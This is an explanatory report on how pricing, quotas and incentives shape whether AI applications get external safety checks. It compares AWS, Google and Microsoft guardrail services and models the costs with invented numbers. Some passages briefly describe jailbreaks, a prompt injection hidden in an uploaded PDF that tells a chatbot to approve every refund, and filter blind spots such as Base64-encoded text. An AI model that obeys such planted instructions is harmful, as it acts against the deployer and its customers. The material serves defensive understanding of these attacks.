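# How pricing and rate limits shape which AI deployments get safety checks

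## How a safety check is added to an AI application and who supplies it

A safety check is software, separate from the AI model, that examines what a user sends to the model or what the model sends back, and can block it. Companies sell these checks as "guardrails", some cloud providers include one with the models they rent out, and a firm with the right hardware can download one and run it. Developers who build an application on an AI model usually have to decide whether to add a check and how much of the traffic to put through it, and prices and usage limits affect that decision.

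A small online furniture shop, for example, might want a chatbot to answer customer questions. It rents a model from a cloud provider rather than training its own, writes a page of instructions for it, connects it to the shop's returns policy, and puts a chat window on its website. A customer writes that a sofa arrived with a torn cushion, asks for a refund, and includes a full credit card number. That message is a prompt, and the prompt and the model's response together make one exchange.

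If the shop uses safety checks, its program sends the prompt to an input check before the model receives anything. Here the check finds a card number. Depending on the settings, the program either stops the prompt and warns the customer, or masks the digits and lets the rest through. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the documentation for a screening service, describes almost the same case, in which the customer gets a warning against sharing financial details. Suppose the shop has chosen masking. The model receives the request without the digits and writes a response promising a refund within 90 days, but the shop's policy allows only 30. Before anything appears in the customer's chat window, an output check compares the response with the policy and finds no support for the promise, so the program replaces the response with a prepared message.

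Commercial services follow this order closely. According to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the service runs all the input checks a customer has chosen at the same time to reduce the wait. If one of them blocks the prompt, AWS discards the call to the model and charges only for the input check. If the prompt passes but the output check blocks the response, the customer pays for both checks and for the response the model had already written.

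The refund example needs the second check because nothing in the customer's prompt was at fault. An input check decides whether to forward a request and has no access to what the model writes afterwards. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a technical report, describes a downloadable check meant to screen that output. Many chatbots display a response as the model produces it, so a check that needs the complete text comes late. OpenAI can return moderation scores alongside a streamed response, but they arrive only after the model has finished, so a deployer must either hold the text back or show it unscreened. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* scores every token (the unit in which models process text, about four characters of English) as it appears, so the application can cut the response off midway.

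An application has more points to check when the model is an agent, meaning that it plans a task and uses tools such as a search engine or an order database. Microsoft offers checks at four points for agents: the user's input, the request the agent sends to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) notes that an agent may run through dozens of steps for a single request. The service it announces lets the deployer pick which checks to run at each step. An agent that screens every step could need many times the two checks per exchange that a plain chatbot needs.

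### Refusals inside the model and checks outside it

Developers train most commercial models to refuse some requests, and the external check is an addition to that training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company trains its models to respond safely and also runs separate classifiers, which are programs that sort text into classes such as safe and unsafe, on inputs and outputs. This layering is called defence in depth, and the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes developers adopting it so that one failed safeguard does less damage.

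*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the distinction by writing the model as a function M that produces an output y from a prompt x. A guardrail G acts on that output, and the user receives y′ = G(y). A rule π assigns 1 to text that the guardrail accepts and 0 to text that it rejects. A deployer can replace or remove G without changing M. The formula covers only output checks, but an input check does the same job on x. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the filters block harmful output without influencing how the model behaves, and the model gets no feedback when a filter blocks its response.

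Under this distinction, the furniture shop's page of instructions belongs with the model, not with the separate checks. A deployer can tell a model to avoid politics or keep a polite tone. Google Cloud lists such instructions among its safety tools, but warns that the model may not follow them and that determined attackers may get around them. It describes its separate filters as robust against such attackers because they are independent of the model. Google sells these filters, however, and Kuamr and colleagues caution that checks which are themselves language models introduce their own vulnerabilities.

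A less disputed benefit of independence is that a deployer can update, adjust and monitor the check without changing the model, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on an earlier input check from the same project, observes. The drawback is that somebody has to add the check, whereas trained refusals come with the model.

### What the checks look for

Harmful content is the oldest target of safety checks. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* divides it into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each at four levels from safe to high. Other lists are longer, such as the one in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which documents a downloadable check named Llama Guard 4. Its fourteen categories include weapons of mass destruction, false information about voting procedures, and specialised medical or legal advice.

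Other checks look for attacks on the model. Meta distinguishes jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to override a model's built-in safety features, from prompt injections, which use untrusted text from users or third parties to make the model follow unintended instructions. A customer who tells the furniture chatbot to forget its rules is trying a jailbreak. A supplier's PDF with a hidden line telling the chatbot to approve every refund is a prompt injection, and the customer who uploads the PDF may not know the line is there.

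Checks for personal data look for items such as card numbers, addresses and social security numbers, and can often mask them instead of blocking the whole message. Checks for unsupported claims, which vendors call grounding or hallucination checks, compare a response with the documents it should be based on. This is the kind of check that would apply to the 90-day refund. Many products also enforce business rules. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters for competitors' names and for topics the deployer wants to avoid. A firm that buys guardrails may therefore be protecting its brand as much as its users.

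These checks work in different ways. A word filter looks for exact matches. A classifier scores how likely or how severe a violation is, and the program blocks anything whose score passes a threshold. In a third method, the program gives a language model a written policy and prompts it for a verdict. Llama Guard, for example, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories on the next. Databricks' *Tutorial* uses this method for its ready-made checks and calls the checking model a judge.

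All of these checks make mistakes. A false positive blocks a harmless exchange, as when a violence filter stops a customer from asking how to get blood out of a sofa after a nosebleed. A false negative lets a harmful exchange through. A stricter threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Model Armor's strictest setting flags text with even a slight sign of a violation, and Google Cloud advises against using it for general content because it blocks too much harmless text. Even a well-set check can still miss harmful content. Model Armor, for example, examines each prompt and each response without the earlier conversation, and does not decode text that a user has disguised in an encoding such as Base64.

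### The four parties

The model developer trains the model. The host runs it on its own computers and sells access, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do through their cloud businesses. The deployer, here the furniture shop, builds an application on the model and offers it to users. The guardrail vendor sells checks and doesn't need a large model of its own. Kuamr and colleagues work at one such vendor, Enkrypt AI, and their paper compares Enkrypt's product with those of Microsoft, AWS and OpenAI, which is a reason to read the paper's rankings with some care.

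Companies often fill several of these roles at once. Google develops the Gemini models, hosts them, and sells Model Armor, which customers can also use with models on other clouds. Databricks, a data-platform company, can place its checks in front of models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and also lets customers connect outside guardrail vendors. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies' sites, screens exchanges in a proxy that relays them between the application and the model. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* argues for such a proxy on the grounds that models differ in how strictly they moderate, so a deployer who uses several gets uneven protection without a common check.

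### Four ways to obtain a check

A host can include the check with access to the model and switch it on by default. Microsoft does this for text models. Its default settings block the four kinds of harmful content from medium severity upwards in prompts and responses, screen prompts for jailbreaks, and screen responses for copyrighted text and code. Only customers whom Microsoft has approved can turn these protections off for the models that Azure, its cloud, sells directly. Google Cloud keeps a few filters permanently on, including one against child sexual abuse material, but leaves its adjustable filters for hate, harassment, sexual and dangerous content off by default on Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. A deployer that never changes the settings, such as the furniture shop, would therefore have much less protection on Google's platform than on Microsoft's.

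The second way is a separate service with metered pricing, which charges by the amount of text or the number of calls. For example, if a vendor bills in text units of up to 1,000 characters, a prompt of 2,500 characters counts as three units. AWS charges only for the kinds of check that a customer has switched on. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a version that screens any text the deployer sends, whether or not an AWS-hosted model wrote it, and reports the units used for each kind of check. This gives deployers fine control, but adding another paid check or screening more text raises the bill. Google's comparison of its safety tools lists "cost and latency" (latency is the added wait) as the drawbacks of Model Armor. It also describes the service as a paid offering for customers with enterprise needs, so small deployers may well conclude that it isn't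 meant for them.

Some companies offer a safety check for free. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an address to which a program can send text or images for scoring, is free for users of the company's programming interface, and OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?* adds that calls to it do not count towards monthly usage limits. The service still has a quota, which is a cap on use per second, minute or month. Under a quota of 100 calls a minute, for example, the 101st call has to wait or fail. OpenAI calls its caps rate limits, the usual term for a cap on speed. The deployer must request the scores, and the model generates its response as normal whatever they are. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so content is blocked only if the deployer acts on them.

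Finally, the deployer can run an open guard model, a safety-check model with weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that anyone can download. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights and fits on a single graphics processor. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two larger sizes under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and the deployer supplies the written policy along with the text to judge. No vendor meters these checks, but the deployer needs a processor to run them and someone who can keep the model working. The deployer also has to test the model, since Meta, for example, optimised Llama Guard 4 for English and expects developers who use other languages to make sure their deployments are safe.

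### Coverage, and what happens when a check cannot run

Coverage is the share of exchanges that are checked. A chatbot that handles 1,000 exchanges in a day and screens 900 of them has a coverage of 90 per cent. A deployer that has a check may still have low coverage if it screens only some of its traffic or skips checks once a quota runs out. Part of an exchange can also go unchecked. AWS lets developers mark one section of a prompt for screening and leave out search results or earlier conversation, and the service reports how many characters it guarded out of the total. If the shop screened only the customer's typed words, it would miss the hidden line in the supplier's PDF.

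Checks can also break down or run slowly, so the application needs a rule for what to do when a check cannot run. It can fail open, which means letting the exchange through unchecked, or fail closed, which means refusing it. Microsoft's bundled filter fails open. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the result includes an error message for the deployer. LangWatch's gateway, which screens responses on their way back to the application, fails closed by default, so an outage of the check produces an error in place of the response. Customers can change this setting. With OpenAI's free scores, the deployer's own code determines what happens, because OpenAI can return an error instead of the scores.

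The furniture shop and a large bank may rent the same model and get the same trained refusals. The checks around the model depend on what the host includes, what the deployer can afford to buy or run, and whether anyone at the firm knows that the checks are off by default. There is little direct evidence that price changes coverage, so much of the case for or against the idea that the way companies sell safety checks leaves some applications without them has to rest on buyers' and sellers' incentives.

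## The economics of buying and selling safety checks

A deployer that looks only at its own accounts will add a safety check if the check saves more money than it costs. Averaged over a month's traffic, the condition for one exchange is:

d·p·L > c + f·m + F/n

The left side is the expected saving from checking one exchange. An exchange has a chance p of being harmful, the check catches a share d of harmful exchanges, and each one that gets through costs the deployer L in refunds, lost customers or legal bills. On the right side, c is the price of checking one exchange. The check also blocks a share f of harmless exchanges, its false-positive rate, and each mistaken block costs the deployer an average of m in lost margin because some customers give up and shop elsewhere. The formula applies f to all exchanges because nearly all of them are harmless. The last term is the fixed monthly cost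 F of integration, tuning and reviewing blocked messages, divided by n, the number of exchanges a month.

Harm can also fall on people who have no dealings with the deployer. If someone uses the furniture shop's chatbot to polish a scam letter, the person who loses money is a stranger to the shop, which may never hear about it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. If E is the average harm to others from a harmful exchange, the test for society as a whole is the same formula with L + E in place of L.

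### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a safety check catches 80 per cent of harmful exchanges, and one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. A harmful exchange costs the deployer $2 and other people $50. The check costs $0.00045 per exchange. It also wrongly blocks one harmless exchange in 1,000, and each wrong block costs the deployer $0.10. The example assumes no fixed cost for now.

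Checking saves the deployer 0.8 × 0.0001 × $2, or $0.00016 per exchange, but costs it $0.00045 + 0.001 × $0.10, or $0.00055, so the deployer loses money. Society saves 0.8 × 0.0001 × $52, or $0.00416, more than seven times the cost. A sensible and fairly honest business would therefore skip a check that is well worth its cost to society.

A price cut could change the deployer's decision, but the price would have to fall from $0.00045 to below $0.00006. The decision would also change if customers, courts or insurers made the deployer bear a tenth of the harm to others. Its own loss would then rise from $2 to $7, and its saving from the check would rise to $0.00056, just above the check's cost.

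The estimate of the check's value to society is rough. It omits the losses of wrongly blocked users, and if those came to more than $3.61 per block, the check would not be worthwhile for society either. It also treats the vendor's price as society's cost. If a vendor charges $0.00045 for a screening that uses $0.0001 of computing, the remaining $0.00035 is a transfer from deployer to vendor, so the screening costs society less than the formula suggests.

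The split between L and E depends on what the check looks for. When the chatbot promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow, the shop pays for the mistake, so E is close to zero and the shop has a strong reason to buy a check for unsupported claims. When the chatbot writes a scam letter or instructions for a weapon, almost all the harm falls on others. Deployers will probably buy checks that protect their own money and brand first, and need more persuasion to buy checks that mainly protect other people.

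### Fixed costs and scale

The table shows monthly totals with a fixed cost of $500 a month, which would pay for perhaps a day of a developer's time. Everything else is the same as before.

| Exchanges a month | Saving to the deployer | Saving to society | Cost of a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.60 | $41.60 | $505.50 |
| 1 million | $160 | $4,160 | $1,050 |
| 100 million | $16,000 | $416,000 | $55,500 |

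At 10,000 exchanges a month, the fixed cost adds five cents to each exchange, about a hundred times the metered price, and a separate check costs more than it is worth to society. At 100 million, it adds $0.000005 and hardly matters. Society gains from the check above about 138,500 exchanges a month. The deployer loses at every volume, because the check costs it more than it gains even without the fixed cost.

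Making the check free doesn't help a small deployer much. When c is zero, the deployer gains $0.00006 per exchange, so it needs more than 8 million exchanges a month to earn back $500. Even a free service is expensive for a small deployer if it takes a day a month to maintain and is expected to catch less than one harmful exchange a month.

The fixed cost is the main economic reason to share a check. If 10,000 shops, each with 10,000 exchanges a month, set up their own checks, they spend $5 million a month on fixed costs. Suppose instead that the host connects one check for all of them at a hundred times the cost of a single shop's setup, or $50,000 a month. The fixed cost is then $0.0005 per exchange, and the total cost is $0.00105, well below society's saving of $0.00416. A shared check will fit some shops badly, but even if that multiplied false positives by ten, the total would be $0.00195,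 still less than half the saving.

Some checks can't be shared, however. A host can screen every deployer's traffic for hate or jailbreaks, but it doesn't know the furniture shop's refund policy unless the shop supplies it. The argument supports shared basic protection, with each deployer handling the checks that depend on its own rules. The deployer also has the stronger private reason to pay for those checks.

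### Why metering invites sampling

A deployer that pays per call can also check only part of its traffic. The simple formula treats every exchange as the same, so under it the deployer should check all of them or none. Two changes to the formula make partial checking attractive.

Suppose first that a deployer benefits from having a check, however few exchanges it covers. A large client or an insurer may ask on a form whether the chatbot has a guardrail, without asking how many exchanges it checks. At the invented prices, a deployer with 100 million exchanges loses $39,000 a month, before fixed costs, if it checks them all. If it checks 1 per cent, it loses $390 and can give the same answer.

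A 1 per cent sample is also a reasonable way to estimate how common harm is and to notice if it doubles. It would contain about 100 harmful exchanges, and the check would flag about 80 of them, along with roughly 1,000 harmless ones that somebody would have to separate out. But it gives almost no protection, since more than 99 per cent of all harmful exchanges would still go through.

Suppose also that exchanges differ in risk and the deployer can tell which are riskier, for instance because an uploaded file is riskier than a question about delivery times. The deployer then has a financial reason to check only exchanges where the saving exceeds the price. In the example, those are exchanges with a chance of harm above 34 in 100,000, while the best cut-off for society is 1.3 in 100,000. Checking the riskiest traffic is a sensible use of money, but metered pricing leads the deployer to set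 its cut-off much too high.

Under a flat fee, or when the host has already included the check, screening one more exchange costs the deployer only the risk of a false positive, which is $0.0001. The check saves $0.00016, so the deployer would screen everything. But in the example it would agree to a flat fee of at most $5,500 a month for 100 million exchanges, whereas a metered vendor would earn $45,000 by screening them all.

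### What security economics adds

The gap between private and social benefit is an old problem in computer security. Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* argued that insecurity is due at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology. It opens with the example of fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who had almost no way to meet it. Banks in those countries could pass losses on to customers and grew careless, so they suffered much more fraud than American banks despite spending more on security.

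This comparison covers a few countries whose banks may have differed in other ways, and the paper gives no figures for it. It supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show its size. Anderson's general rule is that trouble follows when the party able to protect a system isn't the party that suffers when it fails. That rule fits the scam letter very well but fits the mistaken refund badly, because the shop is both parties in that case.

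The economist Hal Varian had made a similar argument in 2000, after attackers took over thousands of home computers and used them to flood large websites with traffic. As Anderson reports it, Varian argued that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. A later survey of the field, *Information Security Economics*, gives the first figure as $20, and neither number was measured. The argument assumes that owners care little about strangers' losses and that nobody makes them pay for those losses. Both assumptions seem plausible for a small deployer whose chatbot helps a swindler. Each owner is free riding, because they enjoy a safer internet if others pay for protection and lose little by not paying.

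Varian wanted the operators of the networks from which the floods came to bear the cost. They could then press their customers to install protection or include it in the subscription. Model hosts are in a similar position to supply safety checks, since many deployers' traffic passes through their systems and their fixed cost per exchange is low. But Anderson gives a reason to doubt that hosts would include strict checks voluntarily. Platforms compete for software developers, and compulsory security makes developers' work harder, so platforms competing for market share tend to leave it out and let users bear the cost. Large hosts have made different choices, with Microsoft applying filters by default and Google making most of its filters optional.

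Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend when it does bear the loss. In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds, and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. Spending z dollars lowers v to S(z, v), with each further dollar achieving less than the one before. The firm chooses z to make

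[v − S(z, v)]·L − z

as large as possible. It therefore stops when one more dollar of security saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, and it accepts the risk that remains.

They proved that the best spending is below 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss vL for two families of the function S, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. For example, with α at 0.00001, β at 1 and an expected loss of $400,000, the firm should spend $100,000, a quarter of the loss. With the same α and β, a firm whose expected loss is under $100,000 should spend nothing.

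The loss in this model is the firm's own. If the firm bore only $2 of every $52 of the $400,000 loss, as in the invented example, its share would be about $15,400. It would then rationally spend nothing on protection, although society would want it to spend $100,000. Gordon and Loeb don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula.

The 37 per cent figure is a poor budget rule for safety checks. It holds for the two families, but theorists who relaxed one of the model's conditions have found cases in which the best spending approaches the whole expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm is indifferent to risk and that the loss is not catastrophic, so the model doesn't cover a chatbot that might help with a weapon. They further assume that the firm already has security staff and faces no new fixed cost. They note that a large enough fixed cost would mean no investment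 at all, which is the furniture shop's position.

### What vendors gain and what buyers can see

A vendor that charges by usage earns the same from a message whether or not the check judges it correctly. More screening brings in more revenue, so the vendor has good reason to want high coverage and little reason to help customers skip low-risk text or run a cheaper filter first. It also earns most by building what buyers will pay for, so features that protect the deployer, such as filters for competitors' names, will tend to come before features that benefit third parties.

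Competition would correct much of this if buyers could tell a good check from a bad one. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. In the model, used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should change hands. But buyers can't see quality. At any price P, only owners who value their cars at less than P will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of P/2 and is worth only three quarters of P to a buyer. Nobody buys at any price, even though every sale would have benefited both sides.

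Anderson used the same reasoning to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Guardrails are hard to judge partly because harm is rare. At 10,000 exchanges a month, the furniture shop has about twelve harmful exchanges a year. A check that catches 80 per cent of them would stop nine or ten, and one that catches 40 per cent would stop about five. The shop can't count the harmful exchanges that get through, because no one reports them, but it will hear complaints from some of the roughly 120 customers a year whom the check blocks by mistake. A vendor that wants to keep the shop's business may therefore do better by making its check lenient than by making it accurate.

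Akerlof's used-car model doesn't fit guardrails exactly. His seller knows the car, whereas a guardrail vendor may not know how its product performs on Dutch customers asking about sofas. Guardrails also sell at different prices, and a market for them exists. The model is most useful as a warning about quality, which buyers do seem to struggle to judge. *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) describes overlapping product categories and vendors who name products after ambitions instead of capabilities. CrowdStrike (2025), a large security company, promised "the industry's first complete AI Detection and Response", which gives a buyer nothing to measure. In November 2026, Agent Security Index's directory page *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 such tools, with the note "Lab: pending" beside products from Amazon, Microsoft and others. Researchers have published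 comparative tests, but a buyer has to know of them and trust whoever ran them.

Who pays for a test also matters. The American government once evaluated the secure computer systems it meant to use. European schemes later let vendors choose and pay their evaluators, and Anderson argued that vendors then shopped around for the most lenient one. In the half-dozen disputed cases Anderson had taken part in, the vendor-paid approach had never worked well. This is one expert's experience, and disputed cases are where failures would be expected, but any guardrail company that benchmarks its own product clearly has the same incentive to choose an easy test.

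### Contracts and price tiers

A guarantee is the simplest way for a vendor to show confidence in its safety check. If the vendor paid for each harmful exchange the check missed, a bad check would be expensive to sell. Akerlof lists guarantees first among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, because they move the risk from buyer to seller.

A contract can instead disclaim any promise that the check will work, or limit what the vendor owes to the fees the customer has paid. At the invented price, the furniture shop pays $54 a year for screening, so under a cap of one year's fees it could recover at most $54, about the combined loss from one average harmful exchange. After a serious incident, the shop or its customers would bear nearly all the damage. Even without a cap, a shop can claim only for losses it has had to bear, and the stranger who received the scam letter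 has no contract with the vendor.

Vendors have fair reasons for such limits. A vendor that charges a twentieth of a cent can't insure every conversation, and it doesn't control the threshold the deployer sets or what the program does with the result. The technical documentation for OpenAI's free scores and Meta's Llama Guard 4 also leaves final responsibility with the deployer, though it isn't a contract. As with the British cash machines, the company has the least to lose from the check's weaknesses even though it knows the most about them.

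Vendors also have reasons to keep good protection out of their cheapest plans. Anderson quotes the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who explained in 1849 why railways ran third-class carriages without roofs. Roofs would have cost little, but with them, passengers who could afford second class would have travelled third. Many software companies similarly disable features on free or basic plans. According to the Agent Security Index, Cloudflare lets customers on all plans find out where their sites use AI models, but sells detection of prompt injection and personal data only to enterprise customers, as a paid extra. Cloudflare's motive isn't certain, since detection uses computing power and enterprise customers may be the ones who ask for it, but either way small deployers on cheaper plans can't buy it from Cloudflare.

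Many vendors publish no price. Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) recorded no public price for 38 of the 62 tools that were not purely open source. The count covers six kinds of agent security product, including guardrails. Negotiated prices let a vendor charge each customer according to how much that customer values protection, which may bring some large buyers a discount. For a small company, having to book a sales call to learn the price in effect adds to the fixed cost of buying.

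### The purchase of guardrail start-ups

Since 2025, established security companies have bought many of the independent vendors. On one day in September 2025, CrowdStrike announced the purchase of Pangea and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, which makes the guardrail Lakera Guard (SiliconANGLE, *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions*, 2025). The prices below come from a list by the research firm Forrester, *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, except for Fiddler AI's. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a combined price for Fiddler and Dreadnode and puts Fiddler's share at about four fifths.

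| Buyer | Start-up | Reported price | Use of the start-up's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Launch of a product line for securing AI |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | about $400 million | Testing agents, filtering prompts and outputs |
| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million | Guardrails for language models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detecting and responding to attacks on AI |
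| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million | Monitoring the use of generative AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Defences around the running model |

The Agent Security Index had found acquisitions for 23 tools, 14 of which had their first recorded deal in 2026. In August of that year, Anaconda, a supplier of data-science software, bought Enkrypt AI, the vendor behind *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, to add security and compliance functions to its platform (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026).

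Fixed costs are one possible explanation for these deals. A company that already runs CrowdStrike's software has a contract, a console and staff who know how to use it, so adding a guardrail from CrowdStrike costs less than starting with a new supplier. The purchases may well raise coverage among such customers. An analyst interviewed in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026) expects some product categories to survive only as features of larger products. This would help the furniture shop little, because it doesn't own a security platform and would have to buy one to get the feature.

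The effect on price is harder to predict. A large supplier can include the guardrail in a subscription, so that extra checks cost the customer nothing, or use it to make it more expensive for customers to leave. The sums paid can't be used to predict the effect, and they aren't evidence of quality, because they reflect what the buyers expect to earn from the products, which depends on sales as much as on detection rates.

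### Reputation, competition and buyers' own tests

Vendors still have some reason to sell checks that work. A security company depends on renewals, and a well-publicised failure would cost it far more than one customer's fees. Akerlof counted brand names among the remedies for hidden quality, because disappointed customers can buy less from the brand in future. By this reasoning, the acquisitions should help buyers. As a start-up, Lakera could lose only its guardrail business, whereas Check Point now also risks the reputation of its other products. Anderson was less hopeful about famous names, noting that managers often buy products they know are second-rate from big suppliers because doing so won't get them fired.

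Vendors of safety checks still compete. HiddenLayer, another vendor of protection for running AI systems, raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Open guard models also limit what vendors can charge, at least to customers able to run the models themselves. But competition works best on qualities that buyers can observe. Fiddler, for instance, advertises that its filter adds less than 80 milliseconds to a request, which any customer can check with a timer. A rival would find it harder to prove that its filter has a better detection rate.

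Large buyers can test detection themselves. With 1,000 known attacks, a buyer could distinguish with little doubt between a check that catches 80 per cent of them and one that catches 70 per cent, and the screening would cost 45 cents at the invented price. Collecting realistic attacks and paying someone to run the test is the expensive part, and this fixed cost is easier for a bank to absorb than for a furniture shop, which can't. Resellers do some of this work for smaller clients. An executive at Presidio, a large American reseller, said in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) that separating start-ups of lasting use from those with narrow features had become a growing priority.

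Small deployers can benefit from these tests without paying for them if they buy the same product with the same settings. If the bank uses a tuned threshold and the shop uses the vendor's default, the shop can learn little about its own protection from the bank's test. The bank will also test mainly for failures that would cost it money, such as leaked account numbers or false promises about interest rates. It has much less reason to test whether its chatbot would write a convincing scam letter to another bank's customers, unless it expects to be held responsible for the loss.

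## What published prices mean for small and large deployers

The worked example above used an invented price of $0.00045 for checking one exchange, which is also AWS's list price for running one content filter on a short question and a somewhat longer response. AWS, Google and Microsoft publish rates for their metered checks, so a deployer can estimate the cost of checking its own traffic. The estimate takes some arithmetic because the companies bill in different units and cap how fast a customer can send text.

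### Current prices and default quotas

AWS's *Model Pricing* lists a separate price for each kind of check, and its *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* lists the caps for each region where AWS runs data centres. A second AWS service, InvokeGuardrailChecks, has its own prices and a cap listed in AWS's *Quotas*. Google's figures come from Google Cloud's *Model Armor* and Google Cloud's guide to connecting Model Armor to other products.

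Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* covers the free allowance and billing rules. The paid rates come from Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a cost guide for customers of Microsoft's cloud. The Microsoft quota is older than the other figures and comes from *Prompt Shields*, the company's documentation from the 2024 preview of a check for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

| Service | Price for text | Price for images | Free use | Default quota |
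|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Guardrails | Per 1,000 text units: content filters $0.15, denied topics $0.15, personal data $0.10, grounding $0.10, each Automated Reasoning policy $0.17 | $0.00075 each | Word filters and pattern matching | 100 calls a second in nine regions, 25 elsewhere; 25 to 200 text units a second for content filters |
| AWS InvokeGuardrailChecks | Per 1,000 text units: content filters $0.07, prompt attacks $0.08, personal data $0.10 | Text only | None listed | 1,500 calls a minute |
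| Google Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens | No separate price | 2 million tokens a month | 1,200 calls a minute per project |
| Microsoft Content Safety | $0.38 per 1,000 text records | $0.00075 each | 5,000 text records and 5,000 images a month | 1,000 calls per ten seconds (Prompt Shields, 2024) |

Denied topics are subjects the deployer has banned. An Automated Reasoning policy is a set of the deployer's rules translated into formal logic, which AWS uses to test a response.

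Buying content filtering and prompt-attack detection separately through AWS's InvokeGuardrailChecks costs $0.07 plus $0.08, the same $0.15 as the standard content filter, which includes both. A deployer saves money with InvokeGuardrailChecks only if it needs just one of the two checks, or if it looks for attacks in prompts but not in responses.

Unlike AWS, Google lists no extra charge for additional kinds of filter. Microsoft charges a single rate for all its text checks but bills Prompt Shields separately, according to Turbo360. Running both Prompt Shields and the harm filter on the same text therefore probably uses twice as many text records as running only one.

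Prices have fallen since these services began. Microsoft launched its service at $0.75 per 1,000 text records and $1.50 per 1,000 images (Zarfati, 2023, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*) and has since halved both prices. AWS cut its prices by 80 per cent for content filters and 85 per cent for denied topics, to $0.15 each (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). These cuts imply earlier prices of $0.75 and $1.00, so AWS's content filter had cost the same as Microsoft's text service did at launch. AWS still charged $0.15 in August 2026.

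A price cut of that size would be a good test of whether price affects coverage if anyone had counted the customers using the filters before and after it, but the announcement doesn't include those numbers.

In February 2025, AWS also raised its quotas from 25 to 50 calls a second and from 25 to 200 text units a second, but only in Northern Virginia and Oregon (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits*, 2025). By May 2026, the cap on calls was 100 a second in nine regions.

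### The cost of ordinary chat

If a token is four characters, 1,000 full text units hold a million characters, or 250,000 tokens. AWS's price of $0.15 per 1,000 units is about $0.60 per million tokens for each kind of check. Microsoft's rate comes to $1.52 on the same basis, and Google's is $0.10.

Real messages rarely fill their units, which widens the gap. AWS and Microsoft round up, so a customer who types "thanks" uses a whole unit. If a customer of the furniture shop writes a 500-character prompt and gets a 1,500-character response, the exchange counts as three units, one for the prompt and two for the response, although the combined text would fill only two. Google counts the same exchange as 500 tokens. The table shows monthly bills for exchanges of this size, with one kind of check from AWS or Microsoft.

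| Exchanges a month | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $4.50 | $0.30 | $11.40 |
| 1 million | $450 | $49.80 | $1,140 |
| 100 million | $45,000 | $5,000 | $114,000 |

Google's free allowance covers the first 4,000 exchanges. Microsoft's would cover about 1,700, but Microsoft stops the service at the free limit, so the shop would need the paid tier.

These are small sums for a small deployer. The $500 a month assumed earlier for integration and upkeep is more than a hundred times the AWS bill at 10,000 exchanges. The 2024 price cut would have saved the shop $18 a month, which is unlikely to have affected anyone's decision about whether to run a check. If a shop of this size runs a text chatbot without a check, the metered price is probably not the reason.

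The same cut would have saved a deployer with 100 million exchanges $180,000 a month, and a deployer that size has good reason to compare vendors. In the earlier example, checking paid for itself only if it cost less than $0.00006 per exchange, and Google charges $0.00005. With the same invented figures for harm and false positives, the large deployer would lose about $39,500 a month by checking everything with AWS and gain about $500 with Google. This assumes that both services catch the same share of harmful exchanges, which can't be determined from a price list.

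### Which deployers reach the quota

In a worked example from Google Cloud's guide, 500 users a minute each trigger two calls, one for the prompt and one for the response, so the deployer needs at least 1,000 calls a minute. The default quota of 1,200 calls a minute would therefore cover 600 exchanges.

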